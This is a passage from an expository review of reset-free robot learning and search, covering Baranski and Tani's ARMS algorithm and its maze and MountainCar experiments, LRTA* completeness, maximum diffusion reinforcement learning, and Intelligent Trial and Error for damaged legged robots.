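Baranski and Tani call this difficulty "the curse of locality". In their example, an agent moves reliably among three regions on one side of a bottleneck and among three on the other, but moves through the bottleneck are unreliable. When such a move fails, the agent rules it out, which cuts it off from the far side. They answer that later, finer sets of regions still contain all the earlier plans, so the agent gets another chance. But the agent changes its regions only where it is, so to get to a distant region it may first have to reach and refine the regions on the way.

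They argue informally that the agent will manage this. The argument includes what they call mild assumptions about how thoroughly the agent wanders, and a rule for linking regions that they describe as frankly heuristic. They say they developed the mechanism mainly through intuition and experiment.

In a world with finitely many states, the agent could record which plans it had tried from each state and never repeat a combination. The combinations would run out, so if every state had a working plan on the list, the agent would have to find one. In a continuous world, the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice, and the working plan for each new state could be further down the list.

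An extra assumption repairs the argument. Suppose that failed attempts always leave the agent within a closed and bounded set of states, and that a robust plan leads from each of them to the goal. A robust plan also tolerates small changes in its starting point, so each plan serves a whole neighbourhood of starting points. Because the set is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. An agent that draws plans at random, without excluding any kind of plan, then has at least some fixed chance q of success on every attempt, wherever it stands. The chance that it is still failing after N attempts is at most

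(1 − q)ᴺ,

which approaches zero as N grows. The agent is then certain to succeed in the sense that a fair coin is certain to come up heads eventually, although q may be minute.

Baranski and Tani's formal assumption about getting stuck is a little too weak for this. It covers only the states the agent can reach with a robust plan. A failed attempt can end in a state that no robust plan leads to, such as being wedged under the carpet. The assumption would have to cover such accidental states too, which would make it much less plausible for a real robot.

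### How long the search takes

The definition of hyperadaptability allows the time t to differ for every problem. No single deadline is long enough for all of them, because for any number of trials there is a gap so narrow that the search needs more. A long run of failures does not show that a problem is unsolvable, because the agent may find the solution at the next refinement. By contrast, a brute-force search does finish on the finite problems that Sarathy and Scheutz studied.

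The size of a complete search depends on its resolution. Suppose the state is described by d numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Dividing each range into ten intervals of width 0.1 gives 10ᵈ cells. A plan with three free waypoints between the start and the goal can put each waypoint in any cell, so there are 10³ᵈ possible plans.

The agent does not have to try every plan, because plans share parts. If the move from s₁ to s₂ fails, every other plan that contains this move will fail there or earlier. Baranski and Tani use this to rule out many plans after a single failure. If the agent records failures by single moves from one cell to another, it has only 10ᵈ × 10ᵈ = 10²ᵈ moves to check.

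| Numbers in the state | Plans with three free waypoints | Single moves between cells | Time to try every move, at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 2.8 hours |
| 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 3.2 years |
| 7 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million years |
| 14 | 10⁴² | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁰ years |

Two numbers describe a position on a floor. Seven describe the hospital robot and its roll of carpet (the robot's position, heading and speed, and the roll's position and angle). Fourteen describe a robot arm with seven joints, with an angle and a speed for each joint.

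Recording single moves reduces the number of items by a factor of 100 in two dimensions and by a factor of 10¹⁴ in 14, but the number left in 14 dimensions is still unmanageable. Halving the cell width to get a finer resolution multiplies the number of moves by 2²ᵈ, which is 16 in two dimensions and about 270 million in 14.

The table also makes the search look easier than it is, in two ways. It shows a move between two cells as either always working or never working, but in a large cell the move may work from one corner and fail from another. It also leaves out the travel needed to reach a cell before the agent can test a move from there.

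However, a search usually ends long before it has tried everything, especially when many plans work. Suppose a plan succeeds whenever each waypoint lies in the correct half of the range for every number. Then one plan in 64 works in two dimensions, but only about one in four trillion works in 14 dimensions. If only two of an arm's 14 numbers affect whether it clears an obstacle, an agent that knows which two can treat the problem as two-dimensional. Such knowledge, whether from an engineer or from learning, can shorten the search enormously without affecting the guarantee, as long as it only changes the order in which the agent tries plans.

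### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

A long search is dangerous if trials can do lasting harm. Suppose each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, because the robot may tip over, fall down an open stairwell or jam the roll for good. If the trials are independent, the chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. For a 50% chance of surviving 10,000 trials, the smallest search in the table, the risk per trial could be no more than about 1 in 14,400.

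The guarantee changes accordingly. If each trial succeeds with probability q and ends in ruin with probability p, and the agent otherwise tries again, then

chance of succeeding before ruin = q / (q + p).

When p is zero, this equals 1 however small q is, so the agent always succeeds eventually. If each trial carries a 1% risk of ruin, an agent that needs 40 trials on average to find a solution has a 71% chance of finding one before it is ruined, while an agent that needs 10,000 has a chance of about 1%. Whether a robot that can break itself succeeds therefore depends largely on how fast it searches.

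In real trials, the risk varies and can depend on what happened earlier. A robot can push gently before it pushes hard, and after nearly tipping over it can avoid similar moves. But to recognise a danger before suffering it, the agent needs some knowledge of how the world works, and the guarantee was supposed to hold without any. Baranski and Tani's method does not help here, because it orders plans in a way that favours short ones, regardless of how much damage a failure would do.

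Some mistakes leave the robot unharmed but make the problem unsolvable. For example, a bad shove can wedge the roll across the gap that the robot could have driven through. The theory assumes that no such mistakes occur, much as Chen and colleagues did for single-life reinforcement learning.

### Real-time heuristic search

Real-time heuristic search, an older line of research, also studies agents that search as they move, and its proofs explicitly account for the lack of resets. The agent must choose its next action within a fixed time, usually before it has found a complete route. It uses a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, such as the straight-line distance.

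The classic algorithm is LRTA* (Learning Real-Time A*), which Richard Korf introduced in 1990. As Thomas and Ruml (2026) describe it in *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, the agent looks a few moves ahead. For each state at the edge of this lookahead, it adds the cost of reaching that state to the estimated cost of getting from there to the goal. It stores the lowest total as its new estimate for its current state, then takes one step towards the state with that total.

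In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid starts with an estimated distance to the goal of 4.2, which ignores obstacles. The best state at the edge of its lookahead is 3 away and has an estimate of 3, so the new estimate for the starting cell is 6. In a dead end, the estimates rise this way with each visit until the way out looks better than staying. Without these updates, the agent could go back and forth in the dead end forever.

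Thomas and Ruml state that a family of such algorithms is certain to reach the goal if every action has a positive cost, the number of states is finite, and the agent can reach a goal from every state. Korf's *Real-Time Heuristic Search* proves that RTA*, a close relative of LRTA*, finds a solution to any solvable problem.

However, Thomas and Ruml point out that LRTA* as originally described is not complete. They draw six states in a row with estimates of 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5. If each move costs 1 and the agent looks two moves ahead, then from the third state it sees the fifth, with a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and steps right to the fourth. From there it sees the second state, also with a total of 3, and steps back to the third. Neither estimate changes, so the agent goes back and forth forever. Thomas and Ruml fix this with an update that also uses the estimates along the chosen path, and they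 prove that the corrected version is complete.

Such a loop can go unnoticed even in a few lines of pseudocode on a finite graph, so an informal argument about a more complicated algorithm in a continuous space deserves some suspicion. Baranski and Tani's agent also has a harder task than an LRTA* agent, because it has to try actions to find out what they do. An LRTA* agent already knows what its nearby actions would do, so it searches in a model over a short range before each step.

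The condition that the goal must be reachable from every state matters in practice. *Anytime versus Real-time Heuristic Search for On-line Planning*, by Cserna, Bogochow and colleagues, compares real-time search with anytime search, which finds a complete plan before the agent moves and then improves it. In simulations of grids, moving points and a double pendulum, the real-time agents almost always reached their goals sooner. But in long open spaces, a simulated robot with inertia kept accelerating towards the goal and could not always brake in time when an obstacle appeared. A robot moving at 2 m/s that can slow down by 0.5 m/s every second needs 4 m to stop. If it looks less than 4 m ahead, it may see an obstacle too late to avoid hitting it.

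Cserna and colleagues also note that real-time agents can revisit states many times while correcting their estimates. If the agents choose unluckily between equally good moves, the number of steps can grow faster than the number of states, which adds to the travel that the table left out.

### Learning within a single attempt

Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, arrive at a similar condition from statistical physics. Reinforcement learning agents often explore by making their actions random, but random actions do not necessarily lead to a variety of states. A two-legged robot that moves its joints at random simply falls over. The method of Berrueta and colleagues therefore rewards variety in the states themselves. In simplified form, the agent maximises the expected sum over time of

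r + (α/2) log det C.

Here r is the ordinary task reward. The matrix C describes how the agent's states vary over a short period, and log det C is large when those states spread out in many directions. The number α sets how much this variety counts.

An agent that does this perfectly is *ergodic*, meaning one very long run visits states in the same proportions as many separate runs would. Berrueta and colleagues use this to prove that if an algorithm can reliably learn a task with this objective from many separate attempts, it can eventually learn the task equally well in one continuous attempt, without resets. As with hyperadaptability, the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. It also assumes that the algorithm can learn the task in the first place.

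They tested the method on two simulated bodies, with ten runs each. A swimmer made of three rigid links cannot get stuck, and in one continuous attempt it learned to swim about as well as it did with resets, with little difference between runs. A walking robot called the ant can flip onto its back and stay there. The theorem does not apply to it, and its results varied more from run to run, although it still did better than two established algorithms under the same conditions. (With resets, it only matched one of them.)

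The swimmer also did better as α rose from 1 to 100, but above 100 it explored too much and swam worse. Berrueta and colleagues say that this threshold is generally hard to predict. An agent with only one attempt cannot find it by repeating the task with different settings.

They add that existing safety methods could in principle stop the ant from flipping onto its back, and that they deliberately left these out to show the effect. Such a method would have to predict that a movement will cause a flip before the ant makes it.

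## An algorithm that searches by acting, and how it performed

Baranski and Tani turned their theory into a program called ARMS (Adaptive Realtime Metasearch over Segraphs). The proof allows an agent to try plans in almost any order, and ARMS chooses what to try next based on its record of successes and failures. In simulation, it learned to navigate two-dimensional mazes almost perfectly but did much worse in four dimensions. The maze experiments did not measure how quickly ARMS solves a single new problem.

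### The graph and the loop

ARMS keeps its record in a *segraph*, a graph whose vertices are ball-shaped regions of state space. An edge from region A to region B represents any attempt to move from a point in A to a point in B. For each edge, the agent counts the attempts, n, and calculates the share that succeeded, r. The edge's size, M, is the volume of A multiplied by the volume of B, so a larger edge covers more possible moves. The product r × M, which Baranski and Tani call the edge's *affordance*, measures roughly how many of those moves work.

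The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses a goal, which is an edge rather than a region. It computes M/(n + 1) for every edge and takes the highest value, so it favours large edges that it has seldom tried. It skips edges that start in a region it has never visited, since it might otherwise fixate on a goal it cannot reach.
2. It looks for the path to that edge with the fewest moves. It leaves out edges that it has blocked and edges whose affordance is below a threshold, though it always allows the goal edge itself. If several paths are equally short, it picks one at random.
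3. It picks a random point in the next region on the path, and the low-level controller tries to go there.
4. If the controller succeeds, the agent adds new regions around the one it has just reached, which is the theory's extension. It then continues along the path, or chooses a new goal if it has reached the old one.
5. If the controller fails, the agent blocks the edge and raises the threshold. If the edge has a mixed record, the agent may also split the larger of its two regions into smaller ones, which is the theory's refinement. It then looks for a new path from wherever the failure left it.
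6. If no path remains, the agent lowers the threshold, removes all the blocks and looks again. The threshold tends to drop further with each unsuccessful attempt to find a path.

In this form, the agent has no task except to explore, so that it can later reach any place on demand.

Taking the shortest path also means that the agent tries shorter plans before longer ones, without needing a separate rule. Each failure removes an edge, so the short paths gradually run out.

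After failures, the threshold restricts the agent to edges that are large and fairly reliable, and the agent relaxes this restriction when it has nowhere left to go. Baranski and Tani use the threshold mainly to control where the agent splits regions. The agent can split regions only where it is, so the threshold steers it towards large edges that work some of the time, where a split is most useful. They call the rule an approximation and "perhaps a hack" that seems to work in practice.

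### When the agent splits a region

After a failure, the agent calculates the *stress* of the edge:

stress = c × n × r × (1 − r).

If the stress exceeds 1, the agent splits a region. The constant c controls how readily it does so. With c = 0.5 and ten attempts, the results are as follows:

| Share of attempts that succeeded, r | Stress | Does the agent split? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 10 × 0 × 1 = 0 | No |
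| 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.45 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 × 10 × 1 × 0 = 0 | No |

An edge that works 90% of the time can still reach the limit, but only after about 23 attempts.

The formula comes from an estimate of how much the agent gains by splitting an edge. Baranski and Tani assume that an edge's usefulness is proportional to n × r². The share r is squared because the agent uses a reliable edge more often and a path through it is more likely to succeed. Suppose an edge with r = 0.5 splits into two equal parts, one that always works and one that never does. The average of r² rises from 0.25 to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the agent can now avoid the part that never works. If both parts still work half the time, the average stays at 0.25 and the agent gains nothing from the split.

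The gain is therefore the variance in reliability among the parts. Baranski and Tani assume that this variance is proportional to r(1 − r) and that each part carries an equal share of the traffic. Splitting an edge that always works or truly never works gains nothing, because its parts would all be equally reliable.

However, an agent knows only its record. If one point in a hundred within a region is reachable, there is a 37% chance that the agent's first 100 attempts will all fail. Its estimate of r is then zero, and so is the stress, even though a split would help. The formula can also be written as

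stress = c × successes × failures / attempts,

so the stress is always less than c times the number of successes. With c = 0.5, an edge needs at least three successes before the agent will split one of its regions. For a one-off problem, the first success may be all the agent needs. The rule therefore mainly helps an agent that will use the same edge again, although a poor record on some other edge can cause the agent to split the region earlier.

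### A blocked corridor

Suppose the hospital robot runs ARMS. Before the carpet arrived, it had divided the corridor into five regions, A to E. The robot is now in A. B, the middle of the corridor, is ahead of it, and C is a strip along the wall beside B. D is further on, and E is the ward doorway. The numbers below are invented, and the regions describe only the robot's position.

| Edge | Size M | Attempts so far, all successful | M/(n + 1) |
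|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 39 | 0.25 |
| B to D | 20 | 39 | 0.5 |
| A to C | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C to D | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| D to E | 12 | 1 | 6 |

Every attempt has succeeded, so r is 1 and each edge's affordance equals its size. The threshold starts at 5, which allows every edge.

The edge from D to E has the highest score, so it becomes the goal. The robot can get there in three moves through either B or C. By chance it chooses B, where the roll of carpet now lies. It drives into the roll, and the controller reports a failure.

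The robot blocks the edge from A to B and raises the threshold to, say, 7. That edge now has 39 successes in 40 attempts, which gives a stress of only 0.49, so the robot does not split anything. But the edge from A to C has an affordance of 6, below the new threshold, and no path remains. So the robot lowers the threshold to 4 and removes the block.

Both paths are available again and equally short, so the robot has an even chance of driving into the carpet roll a second time. After a third collision, the stress reaches 1.39 and the robot splits B into smaller regions.

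In ARMS, an edge can fail again before the agent has tried the alternatives. Baranski and Tani acknowledge this, though they summarise the intuition behind their theory as "just don't repeat your mistakes". The agent may never try even a completely reliable path on the current graph, because failures elsewhere keep pushing the threshold above it. Baranski and Tani argue that the agent will eventually split the edges that cause those failures, making the reliable path available.

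Suppose the robot now tries C, but can reach only a tenth of it because the rest is under the carpet or too close to it, so each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the first seven attempts fail (a 48% chance), the edge from A to C has three successes and seven failures. Its stress is then 1.05, so the robot splits C. (The program divides by n + 1 instead of n in the stress formula, so it would split C only after two more failures.) Some of the smaller regions miss the gap completely, while others cover mostly the gap, so the robot can now learn which ones to avoid.

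If the agent had never driven through C before the carpet arrived, the stress would still be zero after those seven failures. The agent would have to keep picking random points from the whole region until one worked, which takes ten attempts on average.

### Storing the graph in a neural network

Baranski and Tani also describe how a network of neurons could store the segraph. They use a simple form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between units that are active together. Each region has its own unit, and a single update stores an edge between two regions. Training a deep network usually takes many small updates, which would be too slow for a graph that changes after every few attempts.

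The paper compares the units to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. To find a path, the network spreads activity outwards from both the start and the goal, marks where the two waves meet as the halfway point, and repeats the process for each half. The agent can set off before it has worked out the whole path. These features make it plausible that a brain could run such a search, but they are not evidence that any brain does. The search would work just as well with an ordinary graph in a computer's memory.

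### The maze experiments

The first tests used four two-dimensional mazes, two of them square, one triangular and one pentagonal. Each has 25 junctions, and corridors connect them without forming loops, so only one route leads from any junction to any other. Baranski and Tani compared three versions of the agent:

- The naive agent assumes that it can reach every point around it.
- The astute agent receives correct information about which nearby points it can reach.
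- The misled agent receives the same information with every answer reversed.

This knowledge affects only the size of new regions. The astute agent places large regions in open space and small ones where there are walls, and the misled agent tends to do the opposite. Small regions have a low affordance, so the threshold is more likely to exclude them. Misleading knowledge therefore changes the order of the search but doesn't permanently rule anything out.

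To score an agent, Baranski and Tani check whether it can use its graph to get from each junction to each other one. The score is

R = (total length of the journeys it completes) / (total length of all journeys),

so long journeys count for more. If there were only two journeys, with lengths 2 and 8, and the agent completed only the shorter one, R would be 0.2.

Baranski and Tani ran each version eight times in each maze, for 200,000 time steps. All three reached nearly perfect scores after about 30,000 steps. Correct information seemed to speed up early learning, while false information did noticeable harm only in the triangular maze. They take this as a sign that their way of adding knowledge is shallow and doesn't produce the kind of knowledge animals have.

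The agent was also not very sensitive to the initial size of its regions. Baranski and Tani tried the naive agent in one square maze with initial region sizes of 0.3, 1.5 and 7.5, again with eight runs each, and it quickly mastered the maze every time. This matters because nobody can know in advance how fine a division a new problem will need.

An earlier version of the program did less well. In 2024, Baranski and Tani reported median scores of 0.907 to 0.972 for the naive agent after 150,000 steps, and 0.839 to 0.901 for the misled one. Both versions use the same general idea, so the later version's better scores must come from changes in the program or its settings. Details that the theory doesn't specify evidently make a large difference to performance.

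The other maze tests were harder. The table gives the median score at the end of 200,000 steps.

| Test | Runs per agent | Naive | Astute | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 2D mazes | 8 in each maze | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2D maze swapped halfway | 8 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.999 |
| 3D mazes | 16 | 0.897 | 0.880 | 0.526 |
| 4D mazes | 16 | 0.570 | 0.755 | 0.604 |

### When the maze changes

In the swap test, the agent spent its first 100,000 steps in one square maze and its remaining 100,000 in the other. The naive agent recovered completely and the misled agent almost did. The astute agent, which had learned fastest at first, recovered least. The middle half of its runs ended with scores between 0.888 and 1.000, so some runs recovered fully.

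Baranski and Tani conclude that the early advantage of prior knowledge comes with a drawback. They do not explain the cause, but it may be the sizes of the agent's regions. The astute agent had fitted its regions to the corridors of the first maze. Where the second maze had a corridor and the first had a wall, the agent had only small regions, which its threshold tended to exclude. If so, the information was correct when the agent received it, and the problem was in the graph the agent had built with it.

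This result is interesting for work that combines learning with search, but eight runs in one pair of mazes are weak evidence. The test also lacks an obvious comparison, an agent that discards its whole graph at the swap. A naive agent needs about 30,000 steps to master a maze, and the tested agent had 100,000 after the swap, so an agent that started over might have finished with an equally good score. The final scores therefore do not show whether the old graph helped.

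### More dimensions

For the three- and four-dimensional tests, Baranski and Tani generated a new maze for every run. Each had 25 junctions, like the flat mazes, so in principle it was about as complex. To save computing time, they let the agent jump towards its target until it met an obstacle, so each time step covered more ground than in the flat mazes. Scores still fell. The naive agent solved smaller mazes easily, but its median score on these was 0.897 in three dimensions and 0.570 in four.

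The effect of prior knowledge was erratic. Correct information did not help in three dimensions but helped a great deal in four. The 3D results are also reported inconsistently. Baranski and Tani write that the misled agent slightly overtook the astute one by the end, but their table gives the misled agent a median of 0.526 and the astute one 0.880. They also ran these mazes with a simpler rule, in which the agent splits regions based only on the number of failures. This produced similar scores overall and, they say, a more logical relation between knowledge and performance. The text and the table may describe different sets of runs, but Baranski and Tani do not say so, and it would be unwise to rely on the 3D figure for the misled agent.

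The 4D results also varied widely between runs. The middle half of the naive agent's scores lay between 0.410 and 0.781, and the misled agent's between 0.256 and 0.745. Each agent had 16 runs, so the small difference between their medians is weak evidence that either performed better.

Baranski and Tani suspect that the threshold behaves differently as the number of dimensions rises, and the arithmetic supports this. Halving the radius of both regions of an edge reduces the edge's size by a factor of 16 in two dimensions, 64 in three and 256 in four. A small but perfectly reliable edge therefore has a much lower affordance in four dimensions, and the agent is more likely to exclude it. A better threshold might help, but the number of moves to check would still grow.

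### Mastering a maze or solving one problem

A maze with 25 junctions contains 600 journeys, counting each direction separately. A score near 1 means that the agent can complete practically all of them. An agent with a one-off problem needs to complete only one. It may well manage that long before it has mastered the whole maze, though it may not if that journey leads through the last corridor it explores. Baranski and Tani do not report how long the agent took to reach any particular place for the first time, and we cannot work this out from the scores because they measured them only every 10,000 steps.

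Mastery after 30,000 steps is also hard to judge in practical terms. A robot that takes 20 steps a second would need 25 minutes, which would be good for a robot moving into a new building but slow for one trying to get past a single obstacle.

The score also counts a journey as successful if, during the measurement, the agent hits a wall, blocks the edge and eventually arrives by another path. An agent could therefore collide several times on every journey and still get a perfect score. In these mazes a collision only takes up time, but the number of collisions would matter for a physical robot, and Baranski and Tani do not report it.

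The maze tests also don't compare ARMS with any other algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from ARMS and how much from the easiness of a 25-junction maze. A useful comparison would be an agent that divides the maze into equal cells from the start and just remembers which moves have failed. To test the claim about one-off problems, one could put both agents in an unfamiliar maze with a single destination and count how many failed attempts each makes before first reaching it.

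### The MountainCar experiments

Baranski and Tani compared ARMS with another algorithm on MountainCar, a standard reinforcement learning task. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it first has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. The state consists of the car's position and velocity.

Baranski and Tani compared ARMS with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They combined PPO with random network distillation, which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Both systems used the same low-level controller, which the researchers had tuned by hand for ARMS. This makes the comparison fairer, since PPO did not have to learn basic driving.

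ARMS needed a small addition to take account of rewards. The agent sometimes stops exploring and heads for the region with the highest average reward so far. It does this more often when some regions are much more rewarding than the average.

Both systems succeeded almost immediately on the ordinary task, and PPO was slightly better. With a good controller, the task takes only three well-chosen targets, and a wall beyond the goal stops the car from overshooting. Baranski and Tani therefore built three harder versions, with one, three and five hills. In all three, they removed the wall and rewarded the car only if it was almost stationary at the top of the correct hill.

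ARMS did better than PPO on all three versions over 200,000 steps. On the first, PPO slowly got closer but never quite matched it. On the other two, ARMS soon earned large positive rewards while PPO struggled. On the five-hill version, PPO reached the target, but its total reward never rose above zero. It was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

Baranski and Tani's tuning makes the result more convincing because, if it favoured either system, it favoured PPO. They did a small search for good ARMS settings on the first version and kept those settings for the rest, but they searched extensively for PPO settings on each version separately. However, they do not state how many runs they made.

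The result suggests that a systematic search can beat general-purpose reinforcement learning when rewards are rare and the state space is small. The reward lies in a tiny patch of a two-dimensional space, and ARMS is designed to cover such a space thoroughly and store a map that lets it return to states it has visited. PPO has no such map and must gradually build the whole route into its policy. Comparing ARMS with another method that stores a map of visited states would be a stronger test. These tests again measured reward accumulated over many steps, not the time until the car first reached the target.

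### Limits and follow-up

The largest state space in these experiments has four dimensions, whereas describing the hospital robot and its carpet takes seven numbers. Baranski and Tani also had to supply the controllers, and they explain that they tested only fairly simple environments because suitable controllers are hard to build. They mention unpublished experiments that used data from the agent's own attempts to train better controllers. If this works, it would remove one of the method's most restrictive requirements.

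Baranski and Tani list several other limits besides those of the theory. Round regions fit long corridors poorly. A corridor 2 m wide and 20 m long takes at least ten discs of its own width, and these still leave the corners between them uncovered. The path finder counts only the number of moves, so it treats a short, easy move and a long, hard one as equal. It also works on a single flat graph, without first planning from room to room and then within each room. Finally, the agent cannot condense a finished graph into knowledge it could use elsewhere. Baranski and Tani are especially critical of their own way of adding prior knowledge, which they call "inadequate at best or even incoherent at worst".

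All the evidence described here comes from simulations by Baranski and Tani, who work at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, where Baranski is a doctoral student in Tani's unit. Little follow-up is visible so far. OIST's *CNRU Annual Report FY2024* (2025) lists a 2024 and a 2025 conference poster by Baranski on behaviour from a "self-mutating" search process. OIST's *Annual Report FY2025 Tani Unit* (2026) lists the 2025 poster again, but no journal article on ARMS. These reports cover only the unit's work, so they would not show whether another group has tested the algorithm.

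## Trying out a prepared store of behaviours

ARMS has to discover almost everything about a maze by trying to move through it. A robot can manage with far fewer physical trials if it starts with a store of candidate behaviours, usually prepared in simulation. The classic example is Intelligent Trial and Error, which Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (published in *Nature* in 2015). After losing a leg or suffering similar damage, their six-legged robot typically found a new way to walk in about a minute, after eight trials.

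### A map of 13,000 gaits

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers determine its gait. Each number can take 21 values, so there are 21³⁶ possible gaits, or about 4 × 10⁴⁷. Cully and colleagues therefore sort gaits by a much simpler description, the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground. They round each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. An algorithm called MAP-Elites then looks for the fastest gait in each cell:

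1. It simulates 400 random gaits and puts each one in its cell.
2. It picks a stored gait at random and copies it, giving each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulates the altered gait for five seconds, measures how far the robot walks, and works out which cell the gait belongs to.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a slower gait, it stores the new one. It then returns to step 2.

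A gait competes only with others that use the legs in a similar way. So a limp that keeps one leg off the ground stays in the map even if thousands of other gaits are faster, and the robot needs this kind of gait when that leg breaks.

Altering stored gaits also works much better than generating them at random. After 20 million simulated runs, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 m/s, while random sampling had filled about 8,600 with gaits that averaged 0.06 m/s. For the main experiments, Cully and colleagues used 40 million runs per map, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer. The simulated robot was undamaged throughout, so the map contains no information about any particular kind of damage.

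### Choosing the next gait to try

Once the real robot is damaged, the speeds in the map are only predictions, and many are wrong. The robot corrects them by *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding a good option when each test is expensive. It keeps a prediction and an uncertainty for every gait and updates both after each trial. After the first trial, the update is approximately

new prediction for a gait = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait).

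The number k measures how similar the two gaits are. It is 1 for the tested gait itself and approaches zero for very different ones. If d is the distance between the two gaits' lists of six ground-contact shares, then

k = (1 + a + a²/3) × e⁻ᵃ, where a = √5 × d / 0.4.

The uncertainty is approximately √(1 − k²), so it drops most for gaits similar to the tested one. The robot next tries the gait with the highest score, which is the gait's predicted speed plus 0.05 times its uncertainty.

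Suppose a map held only three gaits. Gait A keeps every leg on the ground half the time. Gait B differs from A by 0.25 in one leg, so d = 0.25 and k = 0.75. Gait C differs from A by 0.5 in four legs, so d = 1 and k = 0.06. The robot tries A, which has the highest score. The map predicts 0.38 m/s, but the damaged robot walks at only 0.10 m/s, a shortfall of 0.28 m/s.

| Gait | Prediction before (m/s) | Score before | Prediction after (m/s) | Uncertainty after | Score after |
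|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.36 − 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 − 0.06 × 0.28 = 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

B had almost the same score as A before the trial, but the robot now skips B and tries C. If C reaches 0.28 m/s, the search ends, because the robot stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest remaining prediction. In the real map, a single failure can lower the predictions for over a thousand gaits.

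### Results on the damaged robot

Cully and colleagues made eight maps and used each one five times in each of six conditions, for 240 experiments on the physical robot. The table compares the median speed after adaptation with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its normal length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
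| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, runs took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds, and 90% took between 3 and 16 trials. Only two of the 240 experiments reached the 20-trial limit.

In further simulated tests, each on a robot missing one leg, the full method reached a median of 0.26 m/s after 17 trials. Picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21 m/s, and Bayesian optimisation without the map, working directly on the 36 numbers, reached only 0.04 m/s. Most of the benefit therefore came from preparing the map. Choosing well among the stored gaits, rather than at random, increased the speed by about a quarter.

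Cully and colleagues also built maps that sort gaits by how the body tilts and turns, and with an unpowered leg these gave similar results to the maps that sort gaits by leg use. This weakens the objection that sorting by leg use already anticipates broken legs, though somebody still had to choose a description that puts useful alternatives in different cells.

The task also suits the method. On a flat floor, the walking robot can start each trial wherever the last one ended, whereas the hospital robot's roll of carpet may be in a different place after each push. If the walking robot flips over, the method records a distance of zero, so a fall counts as no worse than standing still.

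### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can build the store without a simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard, Cully and colleagues (2025) collected five hours of data from a real four-legged robot. The system used this data to learn a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and the robot's policy also practised in that model. This produced a store of 4,096 skills that the robot could search by Intelligent Trial and Error after damage.

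This method, URSA, beat the alternatives in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot, with two runs each. It recovered from one case of leg damage within eight attempts. But in simulations with a whole leg out of action, a rival method with only eight skills, all near-optimal for the intact robot, did better. Grillotti and colleagues explain that one network produces all of URSA's skills and that some of them rely on the same legs, so they can fail together.

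Stores can also hold ways of handling objects. *QDTraj* (Kappel, Khoramshahi and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites and 10,000 parallel simulations to find ways of opening and sliding parts of objects, such as doors and drawers. It found an average of 704 different trajectories per task and tested some on a real robot arm. If one trajectory fails, the robot can choose another. However, the method needs a digital model of the object, which is unlikely to exist for a one-off problem.

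Other recent robots recover from damage without a prepared store of behaviours. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues cut a soft robotic wrist with scissors, melted its actuators and repaired it with glue (*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, 2026). The wrist adapted in under a minute, using several models together and a compact description of the damage. Farghdani and Chhabra avoid physical trials because a bad gait could cause more damage (*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, 2025). Their method searches in simulation for up to an hour after the damage, but someone has to specify which legs no longer work.

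Short trials can also mislead, because a gait that looks good at first may deteriorate later. Kim (2026) studied this problem in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, using a simulated six-legged robot that got no resets. Each trial lasted only 0.75 seconds, or 1.5 if it went well, so Kim's method learns beforehand how gaits hold up over 12 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, its final gaits scored 0.106 higher than those of a baseline inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error, and 0.086 higher than the robot's old gait.

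Together, these figures imply that the baseline ended up slightly worse, on average, than a robot that made no attempt to adapt. The baseline had only 24 gaits, and Kim stresses that it does not reproduce the original method. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about trusting a brief success.

### Angry Birds with new physics

A store can also consist of combinations that the agent makes from a few parts. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested such an agent in *NovPhy*, a set of tasks based on the video game Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They paired each of eight changes to the game with each of five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object into a pig. In each of the 40 pairings, the agent played normal levels and then 40 changed ones, designed so that the old solution no longer worked.

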